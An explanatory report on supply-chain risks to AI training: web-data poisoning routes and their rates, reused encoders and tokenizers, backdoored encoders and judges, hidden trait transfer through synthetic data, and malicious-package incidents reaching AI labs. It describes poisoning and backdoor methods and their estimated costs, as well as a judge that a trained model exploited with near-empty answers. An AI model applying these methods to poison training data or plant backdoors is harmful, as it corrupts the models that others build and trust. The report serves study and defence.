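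The filters did badly on code. Poison Fountain's code passed the StarCoder2 pipeline, a public set of filters for source code, 93.6% of the time, against 95.0% for ordinary GitHub files. Reviewers found defects such as reversed logic in 66.5% of the samples they read. Nobody had shown that this code was on GitHub, so the test measured what the filters would do if someone uploaded it. Pass rates for text ranged from 0.1% under DCLM to 50.8% under C4, an older Google corpus, and depended heavily on format. One set of nonsense pages passed FineWeb's filters 91.9% of the time with normal punctuation, but 16.4% without full stops at the ends of paragraphs. A frontier lab's private filters may be better, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the output.

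Graf and colleagues studied a route that doesn't require owning a website, which is to post comments on other people's. They simulated it by replacing comments in archived pages, and estimated three probabilities. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section they could detect, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters. Together:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13% of pages

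They compare this with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison overstates what an attacker could achieve, because reaching 0.13% would require commenting on every suitable page in Common Crawl. The number of attempts needed to poison a fixed number of documents is more informative. To poison 250 documents, a threshold the researchers take from earlier work on backdoors, an attacker choosing pages at random would need to try about 190,000 pages. But an attacker can see which pages have comment sections, and the same estimates imply about 6,300 comments if they tried only those.

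That lower number assumes that Common Crawl visits the chosen pages and that no moderator or spam filter removes the comments first, which the simulation didn't test. The same method also ruled out paid advertisements as a route, because they almost never appeared in the extracted text. Unlike an attacker using split-view poisoning, who knows that a purchased address is in the dataset, an attacker who posts comments can't be sure they will be included, but can easily try again.

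### Encoders that developers borrowed

Training a good image encoder from scratch is expensive, and several developers have started from someone else's. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, did this for a model it released in 2025. According to the *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025), the company began with the weights of Google's SigLIP-SO-400M encoder and adapted them to accept images of any size. *MoonViT SO 400M*, Moonshot AI's page for the standalone encoder, confirms this.

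Moonshot then trained the encoder further on 2 trillion tokens of images with text, followed by another 0.1 trillion to match it to the language model. It then trained both parts together on 2.3 trillion more tokens. The language model came from an intermediate checkpoint of Moonlight, Moonshot's own model.

Zhipu followed the same pattern with a different supplier, Apple. It started GLM-4.5V's encoder from AIMv2-Huge and the language model from its own GLM-4.5-Air. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL appears to be another case. *Penguin-VL* (2026) reports that Alibaba made that model's encoder by continuing to train SigLIP, though this is a rival developer's account. All three models have been released, so the practice extends beyond laboratory experiments.

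Benchmarks can lead developers towards one supplier. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranked encoders paired with language models, and versions of Google's SigLIP 2 took the first nine places. The ranking measures quality and doesn't show how many developers use SigLIP 2, but a developer choosing from the top of the list would choose it. If many did, a flaw in SigLIP 2 could affect many models at once.

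Some 2026 models avoid relying on an outside encoder. According to the Hugging Face page *MoonViT V2*, the encoder in Moonshot's Kimi K3 started from random weights and was trained together with the language model. A third party uploaded both the page and the copy of the encoder it describes, so anyone who downloads that copy has to trust the uploader as well as Moonshot. Penguin-VL's developers started their encoder from a language model's weights, which removes the need for an outside encoder but creates a new dependence if the language model is someone else's.

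Google's Gemma 4 12B has no separate image encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) measured how much seeing an image reduces a model's error in predicting the accompanying text. The reduction for the 12B model ranged from 0.53 to 0.76 nats (a unit of information) across several settings. With about the same number of image tokens, the reduction for a larger Gemma 4 model that has an encoder was 0.20 nats greater. The two models differ in other ways too, so the encoder may not explain the whole gap, but the loss from dropping it looks acceptable.

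The leading closed labs haven't disclosed using anyone else's encoder. OpenAI and Google have less reason to use one, since OpenAI made CLIP, a popular predecessor of Google's SigLIP.

### Tokenizers and base checkpoints

A tokenizer's main component is its vocabulary, a list of the words and word fragments that a model treats as single tokens. Developers sometimes copy one because it saves work and makes two models easier to combine. *MobileVLM* (2023), a paper on a family of small models for phones, reused the 32,000-entry tokenizer from Meta's LLaMA 2 to make later distillation easier, but trained the numbers that represent each entry from scratch. A more significant case is Alibaba's Qwen, which became a major model family. The first Qwen models, in 2023, used OpenAI's published GPT-4 vocabulary as a starting point.

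*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists tokenizer manipulation among the supply-chain risks. An altered tokenizer could split certain words oddly in training and in use. But unlike an encoder's 400 million weights, a tokenizer's vocabulary is a readable list, so engineers can compare two versions line by line.

Copying a whole base checkpoint brings in far more outside material. Academic groups do this constantly because few can afford to pretrain a model, and companies also do it in products. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six smaller reasoning models, made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on answers from its own R1. NVIDIA built its 2025 Llama-Nemotron models from Meta's weights. These were secondary models in each company's range. DeepSeek pretrained the base model for R1 itself, and no leading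 closed lab is known to have built its flagship on another company's checkpoint.

### What a tampered encoder passes on

In *BadEncoder* (2021), Jia, Liu and Gong altered image encoders, including OpenAI's CLIP, so that any picture with a small trigger pattern produced nearly the same numbers as a picture the attacker had chosen, such as one of a truck. They then trained classifiers on top of the altered encoders using clean data, and the classifiers inherited the backdoor. The classifiers had correctly learned which numbers mean "truck", but the encoder produced those numbers for any picture with the trigger. Ordinary pictures still produced almost the same numbers as before, so accuracy on them barely changed and an ordinary benchmark would not have exposed the problem.

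*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders for Large Vision Language Models* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) extended this to models that describe images in words. Tampering with the encoder alone made these models describe things that weren't in the picture, with a success rate above 99%. An attacker can therefore control how the model interprets an image when the trigger is present, but has much less control over anything else, since the encoder doesn't run when a user sends only text.

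Evidence is mixed on whether further training removes such a backdoor. In *CleanCLIP* (2023), Bansal and colleagues considerably weakened backdoors in CLIP models by training them further on clean images and captions, with one added objective for images alone and another for captions alone. They also removed the trigger's effect by training the image encoder on clean labelled images. But in *BadCLIP* (2024), Liang and colleagues designed a backdoor to resist this kind of cleaning, and much of it survived.

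These experiments used far less clean training than the 2.1 trillion tokens Moonshot used to train its encoder. Training on that scale may well erase a backdoor that wasn't designed to last. But developers reuse an encoder for its existing abilities and try to preserve them, as Moonshot did when it resized SigLIP's position data. Training that preserves those abilities may also preserve a backdoor, especially if the trigger never appears in the new data and nothing in the training counteracts it. No known published experiment has tested a tampered encoder after training on the scale of Kimi-VL's.

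The attacker would still have to get the tampered weights to the developer. Checking the file's hash would catch a swap on a download site, but not weights that were already compromised when the supplier released them.

### Whether outside weights are in the product

A useful test for any outside model is whether the finished product's weights began as that model's weights. If they did, any backdoor in that model is in the product from the first day of training, and the developer has to remove it or hope that training does. If the outside model only supplied text, labels or scores, any harm has to pass through those outputs, which the lab can store and inspect.

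| Model | Outside part | Is it in the finished model? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | Google's SigLIP encoder | Yes, after much further training | *Kimi-VL Technical Report* |
| GLM-4.5V | Apple's AIMv2 encoder | Yes, as the encoder's starting weights | *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* |
| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP encoder | Yes, if the second-hand account is right | *Penguin-VL* |
| Kimi K3 | No outside encoder | No | *MoonViT V2* |
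| MobileVLM | LLaMA 2 tokenizer, CLIP encoder | Yes, though a tokenizer has no weights | *MobileVLM* |

Zhipu built one pretrained model into GLM-4.5V and used another to filter its training data. GLM-4.5V's encoder started from Apple's weights, so those weights are in the model, however much they have changed. Zhipu also ran a CLIP model over its image-text pairs and discarded those that scored below 0.3 for relevance. The CLIP scores determined which pictures GLM-4.5V learned from, but none of that CLIP model's weights are in GLM-4.5V.

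## Open models that filter, grade and write training data

Developers also use other organisations' models to filter, grade and write training data, without including those models' weights in the finished product. A filter, such as the CLIP model that Zhipu used, selects from existing documents. A judge scores answers to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A generator writes training text.

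Filtering, grading and writing training data would give an attacker very different amounts of control. A corrupted filter can keep or drop a page but can't add text to it, so the attacker also has to get the page into the crawl. A corrupted judge can only reward answers that the model in training already sometimes produces. A corrupted generator has neither limit, because it produces the text itself.

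### How Llama 3's ratings became a filter

The best-documented filter is the one Hugging Face built for FineWeb-Edu, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). The team had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They told the model to look for school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

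To rate everything else, they trained a small classifier to imitate Llama 3's ratings. An encoder from the data company Snowflake turned each page into a list of numbers, and a linear formula turned those numbers into a score. They fitted the formula to 410,000 of the ratings and left the encoder unchanged. They kept the pages whose scores rounded to 3 or more, which totalled 1.3 trillion tokens.

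A small model trained on 350 billion tokens of the filtered data, FineWeb-Edu, scored 37% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 33% for one trained on unfiltered FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, filtering raised the score from 46% to 57%. Penedo and colleagues add that the training data for Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 went through the same kind of filter.

The classifier was tested against the remaining 50,000 Llama 3 ratings, which were treated as correct. This test measures whether the classifier agrees with Llama 3, so it can't detect mistakes that Llama 3 makes consistently.

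The pipeline depends on two outside models, Llama 3 and the encoder, and an attacker would gain more by tampering with the encoder. Suppose someone had altered Llama 3 to give the highest score to any page containing a rare phrase. The classifier could learn this only if the phrase appeared among the 460,000 rated pages. If one page in 10 million contained it, the sample would hold an average of 0.046 such pages, so it would almost certainly contain none. The encoder processes every page in the corpus, so a backdoor there could affect every page with the phrase. Nobody has reported tampering with either model.

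### What filtering does to a planted phrase

An attacker can also leave the filter alone and write pages that it scores highly. Suppose a corpus has N tokens, the filter keeps K of them, and a fraction r of the planted text passes. The planted text's share of the corpus then changes by a factor of:

r × N / K

If FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps all of the planted text, that text's share of the corpus grows by a factor of about 11.5, because the filter cuts FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Planted pages with 15 million tokens would make up one millionth of FineWeb and 11.5 millionths of FineWeb-Edu. If the filter kept them only at the average rate, about 8.7%, their share wouldn't change. A less strict filter lowers the maximum factor. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another corpus built from FineWeb, reports that a version of FineWeb-Edu with a minimum score of 2 keeps 5.4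 trillion tokens, so the planted text's share could grow there by a factor of at most about 2.8.

The filter raises the share of planted pages without increasing their number. Graf and colleagues used a threshold of 250 documents, which is a count. If the count matters more than the share, the factor of 11.5 overstates the attacker's gain. But a training run of the same length also repeats a smaller corpus more often. Training for 15 trillion tokens on FineWeb-Edu alone would show the model each planted page 11 to 12 times. Labs mix many sources and would rarely repeat one that often, though some repetition is normal. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists five passes over one NVIDIA dataset and six over part of another.

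### How later filters reused and extended the method

Other developers have copied FineWeb-Edu's method and sometimes reused its scores. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used 100 texts to choose which language model should rate Romanian pages. The researchers rated 50 themselves. The other 50 were translated from FineWeb-Edu and kept the scores from its classifier, which was trained to imitate Llama 3's ratings. The researchers therefore chose their rating model partly by how well it agreed with that classifier.

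NVIDIA grades pages with three classifiers, which Su and colleagues (2024) describe in *Nemotron-CC*. One comes from the open DCLM project, one was trained on ratings from a Mistral model, and one was trained on ratings from an NVIDIA model. Each page receives the highest of its three grades. This recovers good pages that one classifier misses, but it also means that a planted page needs a high grade from only one of them.

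These classifiers gave high grades to some advertisements and everyday conversations, and NVIDIA noticed only after it had begun training its Nemotron 3 Nano model. According to the *Nemotron 3 Nano* paper, the company had Qwen3 translate web pages from nine languages into English, then kept the translations its classifiers graded highly. Before releasing the dataset, it ran another filter, which removed about 10.6% of the tokens and slightly improved benchmark scores in an internal test. The mistake was accidental and probably did the model little harm. But worthless text got past the filters of a company that checks its data carefully, and planted text written to score well would have had a better chance of getting through.

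### Judges that set the reward

For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA trained a judge from Qwen3-235B, one of Alibaba's larger models. The judge compares two answers to the same request, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. During training, it received a higher reward the closer its scores came to those in the training data. That data came from the HelpSteer3 dataset, a set of synthetic safety examples, and votes from LMArena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots.

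NVIDIA then used the judge to train Nano, which wrote 16 answers to each request. NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. An answer's basic reward was the average of the scores from its two comparisons, which NVIDIA then adjusted for length.

In the usual form of this method, training compares each reward with the group average. Suppose a tampered judge gives 5 to an answer that praises some product and 3 to each of the other 15. The average is 3.125, so the favoured answer gets a relative reward of +1.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. Over thousands of requests, this could teach the model to praise the product. But if the attacker's trigger is a code word that never appears in the requests or answers, the judge cannot reward the model for responding to it.

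NVIDIA also used a Qwen3 model as a judge without retraining it. For 12,000 reinforcement-learning tasks on long documents, one version of Qwen3-235B wrote the questions and another graded Nano's answers. A blind spot that both versions shared could have affected the questions and the grades.

### Experiments on backdoored judges

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, trained judges to inflate the score of any answer containing a trigger. Poisoning 1% of a judge's training data with a one-token trigger roughly tripled the attacker's score. An attacker who could only plant text on the web, hoping it would end up in the judge's training data, gained about 20%. An attacker who controlled the judge's weights could raise a score from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5, and this case is closer to what a lab risks when it downloads a judge from a dishonest supplier. As a defence, averaging the judge's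 weights with those of another model almost eliminated the backdoor.

*BadJudge* measured scores but didn't train another model on them. An earlier paper, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), by Rando and Tramèr, did both. They mislabelled harmful answers as good when the request contained a secret word, then trained a judge on the labels and a chatbot on the judge's scores. Poisoning 0.5% of the labels cut the judge's accuracy at spotting harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the word was present. Making the chatbot comply with harmful requests containing the word took about ten times as many poisoned labels (about 5%), at least for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

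*BadReward* (2025) extended the attack to image generators by poisoning a judge's training examples without mislabelling any of them. Generators trained against that judge produced biased or violent pictures of chosen subjects.

Judges can also fail without an attacker. Zhao and colleagues found that judges often accepted a lone colon or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). They discovered this when a model they were training collapsed into writing little else, because the judge kept rewarding it. A judge that slightly favoured one kind of advice would be much harder to notice than a collapse like that, because the answers would still look good.

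### Models that write the training text

NVIDIA used Qwen3-235B to generate science training data for Nemotron 3 Nano. It first selected 4.5 million of about 14 million advanced scientific texts, covering many topics. The model read each text and wrote a difficult question inspired by it, then answered the question in a separate step without seeing the text. NVIDIA filtered out the model's verbal quirks, limited the length, and kept 4.3 million examples, or 31.7 billion tokens. It describes no step that checks whether the answers are right.

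Web text went through a similar process on a larger scale. NVIDIA had a smaller Qwen3 model rephrase medium-to-high-quality pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Another Qwen3 model rewrote all of NVIDIA's newly collected Python code. NVIDIA checked the code for syntax errors and ran Pylint, a program that flags poor style and common mistakes, but well-written code with a deliberate security flaw could pass both checks.

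NVIDIA also used outside models to generate data on sensitive subjects for its 2026 model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that Qwen3-235B wrote the reasoning for multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios, which NVIDIA then used in pretraining. Data from outside models can raise test scores. When NVIDIA added factual questions that Qwen3 had written from Wikipedia articles to the training data for an intermediate version of Nano, the model's score on a multiple-choice version of the SimpleQA test rose from 40% to 50%.

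The two reports also name the models that wrote the fine-tuning examples:

| Type of example | Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025) | Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.2 and a variant |
| Competition programming | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Ordinary conversation | GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3 | GLM-5 |
| Fixing software bugs | Qwen3-Coder | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-Coder |
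| Using a command line | Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |

Most of the suppliers changed within six months. An attacker inside one supplier couldn't have counted on NVIDIA using that supplier's next model for the same job, though NVIDIA was likely to use it for something.

Most of the models in the table are Chinese, partly because the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, writes that without two American releases that October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. A model's country of origin is weak evidence of whether someone has tampered with it. But NVIDIA found during internal audits that some generators occasionally wrote answers that promoted nationalistic narratives or favoured particular political entities. It removed those answers by searching for phrases such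 as "our nation" and "our values", a method that works only when the bias is explicit.

A model can be trained on text from a generator that its developers never ran. The German and English model took 5.9% of its training tokens from a specialised NVIDIA dataset, much of which Qwen3 wrote. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that another model described as sovereign used NVIDIA data written by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. NVIDIA's terms require anyone who releases a model trained on that data to comply with the Qwen and DeepSeek licences too. The text's origin is therefore tracked for legal purposes, but security engineers don't yet have an equivalent because, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, existing systems of signed build records can't represent a model with many parents in different organisations.

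A developer can also hire a contractor to prepare all its training data. One such contractor, DatologyAI, curated all the pretraining data for the model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of it. Arcee, the developer, therefore had to trust both the generator and DatologyAI's choice of it.

### The reports about Meta, and what closed labs don't say

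The most specific claim about a leading closed model is a press report that Meta's team was using Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen to train a model codenamed Avocado. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* attributes this to Bloomberg. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, that Meta was working on Avocado and might keep it closed (Bloomberg Law, *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model*, 2025).

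The claim is plausible, since NVIDIA does the same openly, but the evidence is thin. Gao and Chen repeat it in *Meta's next AI model, 'Avocado,' signals shift to closed development* and note that nobody knew which Qwen model Meta had used. They describe the OpenAI models as proprietary, whereas gpt-oss has open weights. Both articles rely on Bloomberg, so they don't independently confirm the claim. Neither explains what "using" meant. Meta might have trained Avocado on Qwen's answers, used Qwen as a judge, or done something less direct.

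Avocado probably became Muse Spark, the closed model that Meta later released. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta made its open Glimmer models by distilling Muse Spark. If Bloomberg's sources were right, Glimmer may have learned from Qwen indirectly, through Muse Spark.

Other closed labs disclose even less. OpenAI mentions unnamed "third-party models" but doesn't say whether they wrote text, graded answers or did something trivial. Penedo and colleagues say that developers often guard how they choose pretraining data as a trade secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind aren't known to have published which model rated their web pages, what score a page needed, or which judge graded their latest models' answers. Outsiders can't tell from this how much the labs depend on open models.

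### Traits hidden in number sequences

Searching a generator's text for suspicious phrases works only if the generator's traits show in the wording. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the traits didn't show. The researchers told a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. A program threw out every reply that wasn't a short list of numbers in an approved format. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they asked for its favourite animal, the student's answer was "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before fine-tuning.

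The same thing happened with a more harmful trait. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code, and also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. The students still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers.

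The transfer largely depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano didn't reliably affect Qwen2.5-7B, or vice versa. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which the researchers report share initial weights, did affect each other.

Simple mathematics explains why a shared start matters. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's starting weights plus a small change d, which includes the trait. On any given input, the two models' outputs differ by roughly Jd, where J is a matrix describing how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A training step that shrinks the squared difference moves the student's weights by an amount proportional to JᵀJd. The part of that step that points along d is proportional to:

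d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the teacher's change, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers one small step, but real fine-tuning takes thousands.

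Later work has reproduced the effect but found it fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Schrodi and colleagues found it in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They traced it to the few tokens where teachers with different biases would have written something different, and found that rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. The 2026 paper argues that the effect is a product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains the GPT results. If the argument is right, a lab that updates all of a model's weights faces much less risk from the effect.

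*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports a more realistic test, which also found no transfer. Across 76 pairs of questions, the teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, showed 45 points more censorship on topics sensitive to China than on matched controls. Students trained on its financial reasoning got better at finance but were no more censored than the American models they started from. The researchers work for CTGT, which released one of these students and so benefits from the result. They also tested only whether an ordinary bias transfers through text about an unrelated subject, and nobody was trying to make it transfer.

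*Phantom Transfer* (2026) adapted the owl experiment to ordinary instructions and answers, and reports that deliberate poisoning worked even when the teacher and student were different models. A lab that trains its own base model is therefore reasonably safe from accidental transfer of this kind, but perhaps not from a teacher designed to cause it.

### Where labs use their own models

One objection is that this dependence matters little at the frontier, because the leading labs have better models of their own and will use them for the important steps. The evidence supports much of this. OpenAI says that it uses its own GPT-5 models for synthetic data, and Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark. NVIDIA also appears to have switched from Qwen3 to its own model as the base for its judge, since the judge it released with Nemotron 3 Ultra has that model's name and size.

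For the last stage of Ultra's training, NVIDIA also made more than ten specialist teachers from versions of Ultra itself. The student writes an answer, and the teacher for that subject scores each token:

score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 50% and the student gives it 25%, the score is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the student more likely to produce that token. Scoring each token gives the student far more detailed guidance than a single reward for the whole answer. NVIDIA used only its own models as teachers.

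But outside models also influenced those teachers. NVIDIA used gpt-oss-120b to create the starting material for one of them, and for office tasks it used recorded work by an unnamed "strong model". The teachers and the student also share a base model, the condition under which Cloud and colleagues saw hidden traits transfer. A trait that a teacher picked up from outside text might therefore pass easily to the student. Nobody has tested this on Nemotron, and the trait would first have to survive in the teacher.

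NVIDIA also took some examples from OpenResearcher, a public dataset of more than 97,000 records of gpt-oss-120b searching for information and writing up what it found. NVIDIA kept about 21,700 that it could use commercially and didn't regenerate them with its own model.

Small open tools also filter text before any of a lab's large models process it. FineWeb's pipeline drops pages that fastText, an open-source classifier from Meta, scores below 0.65 for English, as well as pages from sites on an outside blocklist of adult content. NVIDIA used langdetect, a free package on PyPI, to discard translated examples for Nano that weren't mainly in the right language. An attacker who controlled one of these tools could remove text from the training data, but would struggle to teach a model anything specific that way. The greater danger is that a compromised release of langdetect could run the attacker's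 code on the machines that prepare the training data.

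## Attacks on open-source packages that reached AI developers

Attackers have got malicious packages onto machines at OpenAI and Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. Most of the malware was built to steal passwords and access keys, and neither company has reported a change to a model. But malware designed to tamper with training could arrive the same way, so these cases are a good test of the first three conditions: dependence, upstream compromise and admission.

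An attacker can compromise a component upstream by stealing a maintainer's publishing credentials, such as a password or an access token (a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password). An attacker can also abuse the project's CI/CD pipeline so that the project's own machines build or publish the malicious version, or deceive a maintainer, as Jia Tan did at xz. Another method is to leave the project alone and publish a package that the package manager will install in place of the real one. These methods are easy to combine, because a malicious package can steal the token used to publish the next one.

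### PyTorch in 2022 and 2023

In the torchtriton attack, the attacker uploaded a fake package to PyPI with the same name as a genuine one that PyTorch kept on its own index. The package manager, pip, gave priority to PyPI, so anyone who used pip to install a nightly version of PyTorch on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022 got the fake. The attacker hadn't changed PyTorch's code or broken into its accounts.

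PyTorch reported that the data the malware took included the contents of the folder that holds SSH keys, the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder, and environment variables, settings that often contain passwords. The malware skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, so it couldn't have copied the weights of a language model. It ran only when a program loaded the Triton package, which PyTorch doesn't do by default, so some people would have installed the malware without running it. Users of the stable version of PyTorch were unaffected.

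According to Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project*, the uploader later claimed to be a legitimate researcher who did not want to steal secrets and had told Facebook about the problem on 29 December. PyTorch says it learned of the package on 30 December. Dark Reading also reports that some experts called PyTorch's warning a false alarm after the uploader's claim. Paul Ducklin of the security company Sophos disagreed, because the program had deliberately taken people's data, whatever its author intended.

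The most worrying detail for training is that the attacker imitated Triton, the language in which OpenAI and others write GPU kernels. The fake package kept the functions that PyTorch needed. On any machine training a model with that nightly version, the attacker could have put code in the layer that does the arithmetic, but they used the package to copy files. A lab would be unlikely to begin a long run on a nightly version, though its engineers might well try one on their own machines.

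The following year two security researchers, John Stawinski and Adnan Khan, showed that an attacker could have attacked PyTorch's own releases. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* explains that PyTorch tested proposed changes on some of its own machines, which ran code from previous contributors without waiting for a maintainer's approval. The researchers became contributors, ran their code on the machines and collected access tokens. The tokens gave them access to more than 93 PyTorch repositories, including private ones, and administrative control over several.

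Stawinski says this access would have let them upload malicious releases and possibly change PyTorch's main code. They did neither. To prove they had the access without causing harm, they added his name to the title of an existing release. They reported the problem to Meta in August 2023, and two months later Meta said it considered the problem mitigated. Meta paid them $5,000.

The demonstration is strong evidence that a framework frontier labs use could have been compromised upstream, but weaker evidence about how many people would have received a malicious version. The researchers could write to storage that held PyTorch releases, but they didn't know who downloaded from it. They also found thousands of other projects vulnerable to the same attack.

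In December 2024, an attacker published a malicious release of Ultralytics, an AI library with almost 60 million downloads. Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* describes how the attacker exploited a known and previously reported weakness in the library's build process. The release downloaded a cryptocurrency miner onto the victim's machine. Miners are among the easier kinds of malware to notice because they use a lot of computing power. Code that altered a few gradients would be harder to notice because it would use hardly any.

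### How TeamPCP got from one project to the next

Google says that the most far-reaching supply-chain incidents it tracked in 2025 and early 2026 mostly involved code repositories, dependencies or developer tools. A criminal group called TeamPCP carried out many of the best-known attacks of 2026. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes TeamPCP as a group that extorts money from its victims and is blamed for the longest-running series of software supply-chain attacks so far.

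Krebs quotes Andy Greenberg of *Wired* on TeamPCP's method. The group plants malware in a tool that programmers use. Some of the programmers who install it maintain tools of their own, and the malware steals the credentials they publish with. TeamPCP then uses those credentials to release malicious versions of their tools, and the cycle repeats. The malware can reach an AI lab without the group targeting one, if the cycle continues until it compromises something that the lab's staff install.

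The cycle reached AI software through Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks other software for known vulnerabilities. Projects run such scanners in their CI/CD pipelines, alongside the tokens they use for publishing. According to *В Австралии арестовали двух участников хак-группы TeamPCP* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Xakep, a compromised version of Trivy ran in the LiteLLM project's pipeline and gave the hackers an access token. They used it to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, two of which are listed by Corgea (2026), a security company.

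LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many companies' models through one interface. An AI developer might well use it to send prompts to the outside models that write or grade its training text. Malicious code in LiteLLM could then, in principle, change the replies before the developer saved them. The altered data could reach the training cluster even if LiteLLM never ran there. The attackers in March had the simpler aim of stealing credentials.

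The companies that the malicious LiteLLM reached included Mercor, a contractor that supplies AI labs with training data made by human experts. A lab that hires such a contractor has to trust another organisation. A thief who copies the contractor's files may learn what the lab is teaching its next model. Someone who could change the files before delivery might be able to poison that model, and the lab's own checks on open-source packages wouldn't apply to data from a supplier it had hired.

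The security companies CloudSEK and Hudson Rock calculated, according to Xakep, that the malicious LiteLLM took secrets from 434,000 CI/CD pipelines in 40 minutes. The Australian Federal Police estimate that TeamPCP's whole campaign affected more than 1,000 organisations and stole over 500,000 credentials. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because even if every stolen credential came from LiteLLM, the police total would amount to only about 1.15 per pipeline, and a pipeline often holds several. But one organisation can run thousands of pipelines, and the police total may rise as they examine what they seized. Until someone reconciles the estimates, the police figure is safer to use, as a minimum.

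The SANS Internet Storm Center reports that hackers used credentials linked to the Trivy attack to steal source code from Cisco, the network-equipment company. An attacker who wanted to alter a model would also have to use stolen credentials to reach source code, and then change it unnoticed.

TeamPCP also takes over publishing accounts without malware. The FBI alert *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) warns companies that the group exploits npm maintainers' accounts whose recovery email addresses are on expired domains. Carlini and colleagues had found that an image dataset also relied on lapsed domains, which let a stranger replace its pictures.

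### Two incidents at OpenAI in six weeks

Malicious code came closest to OpenAI's products through Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) states that attackers compromised the library on 31 March. An automated workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version. The workflow had access to the certificate used to sign ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser, which lets Macs verify that these apps come from OpenAI.

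OpenAI concluded that the malware probably didn't get the certificate, based on when the malware ran and when the workflow loaded the certificate. The company replaced it anyway. It also hired an outside forensics firm, checked that nobody had used the old certificate for unexpected software, and checked its published apps for unauthorised changes. It blamed the incident on an error in how it had configured the workflow.

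Nothing suggests that this workflow was connected to training, but the malicious code ran inside a frontier lab's own build system, where it could have accessed a valuable secret. Labs also use automated builds to make the container images that they send to training clusters. If an image-building workflow had downloaded the same release, the attacker could have added code to the image. The Axios case is better evidence about admission than an infected laptop is, because the workflow downloaded the new version automatically, without anyone at OpenAI having to make a bad decision that day.

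OpenAI sped up new protections after this incident, but the two devices that the TanStack attack reached on 11 May didn't have them yet. OpenAI temporarily restricted its workflows for deploying code in response, and says the attackers took only credentials from its internal repositories. The certificates exposed this time covered its apps for iPhones, Windows and Android as well as Macs.

The attack on TanStack was part of a much larger one. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counted 404 malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. The affected packages included 42 from TanStack and 65 from UiPath, which sells automation software. SafeDep, which sells protection against such attacks, describes the attack as the first campaign to cover both registries. This puts AI developers in particular at risk, because most AI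 software is written in Python and a web programmer's infected laptop can now lead to a malicious Python package.

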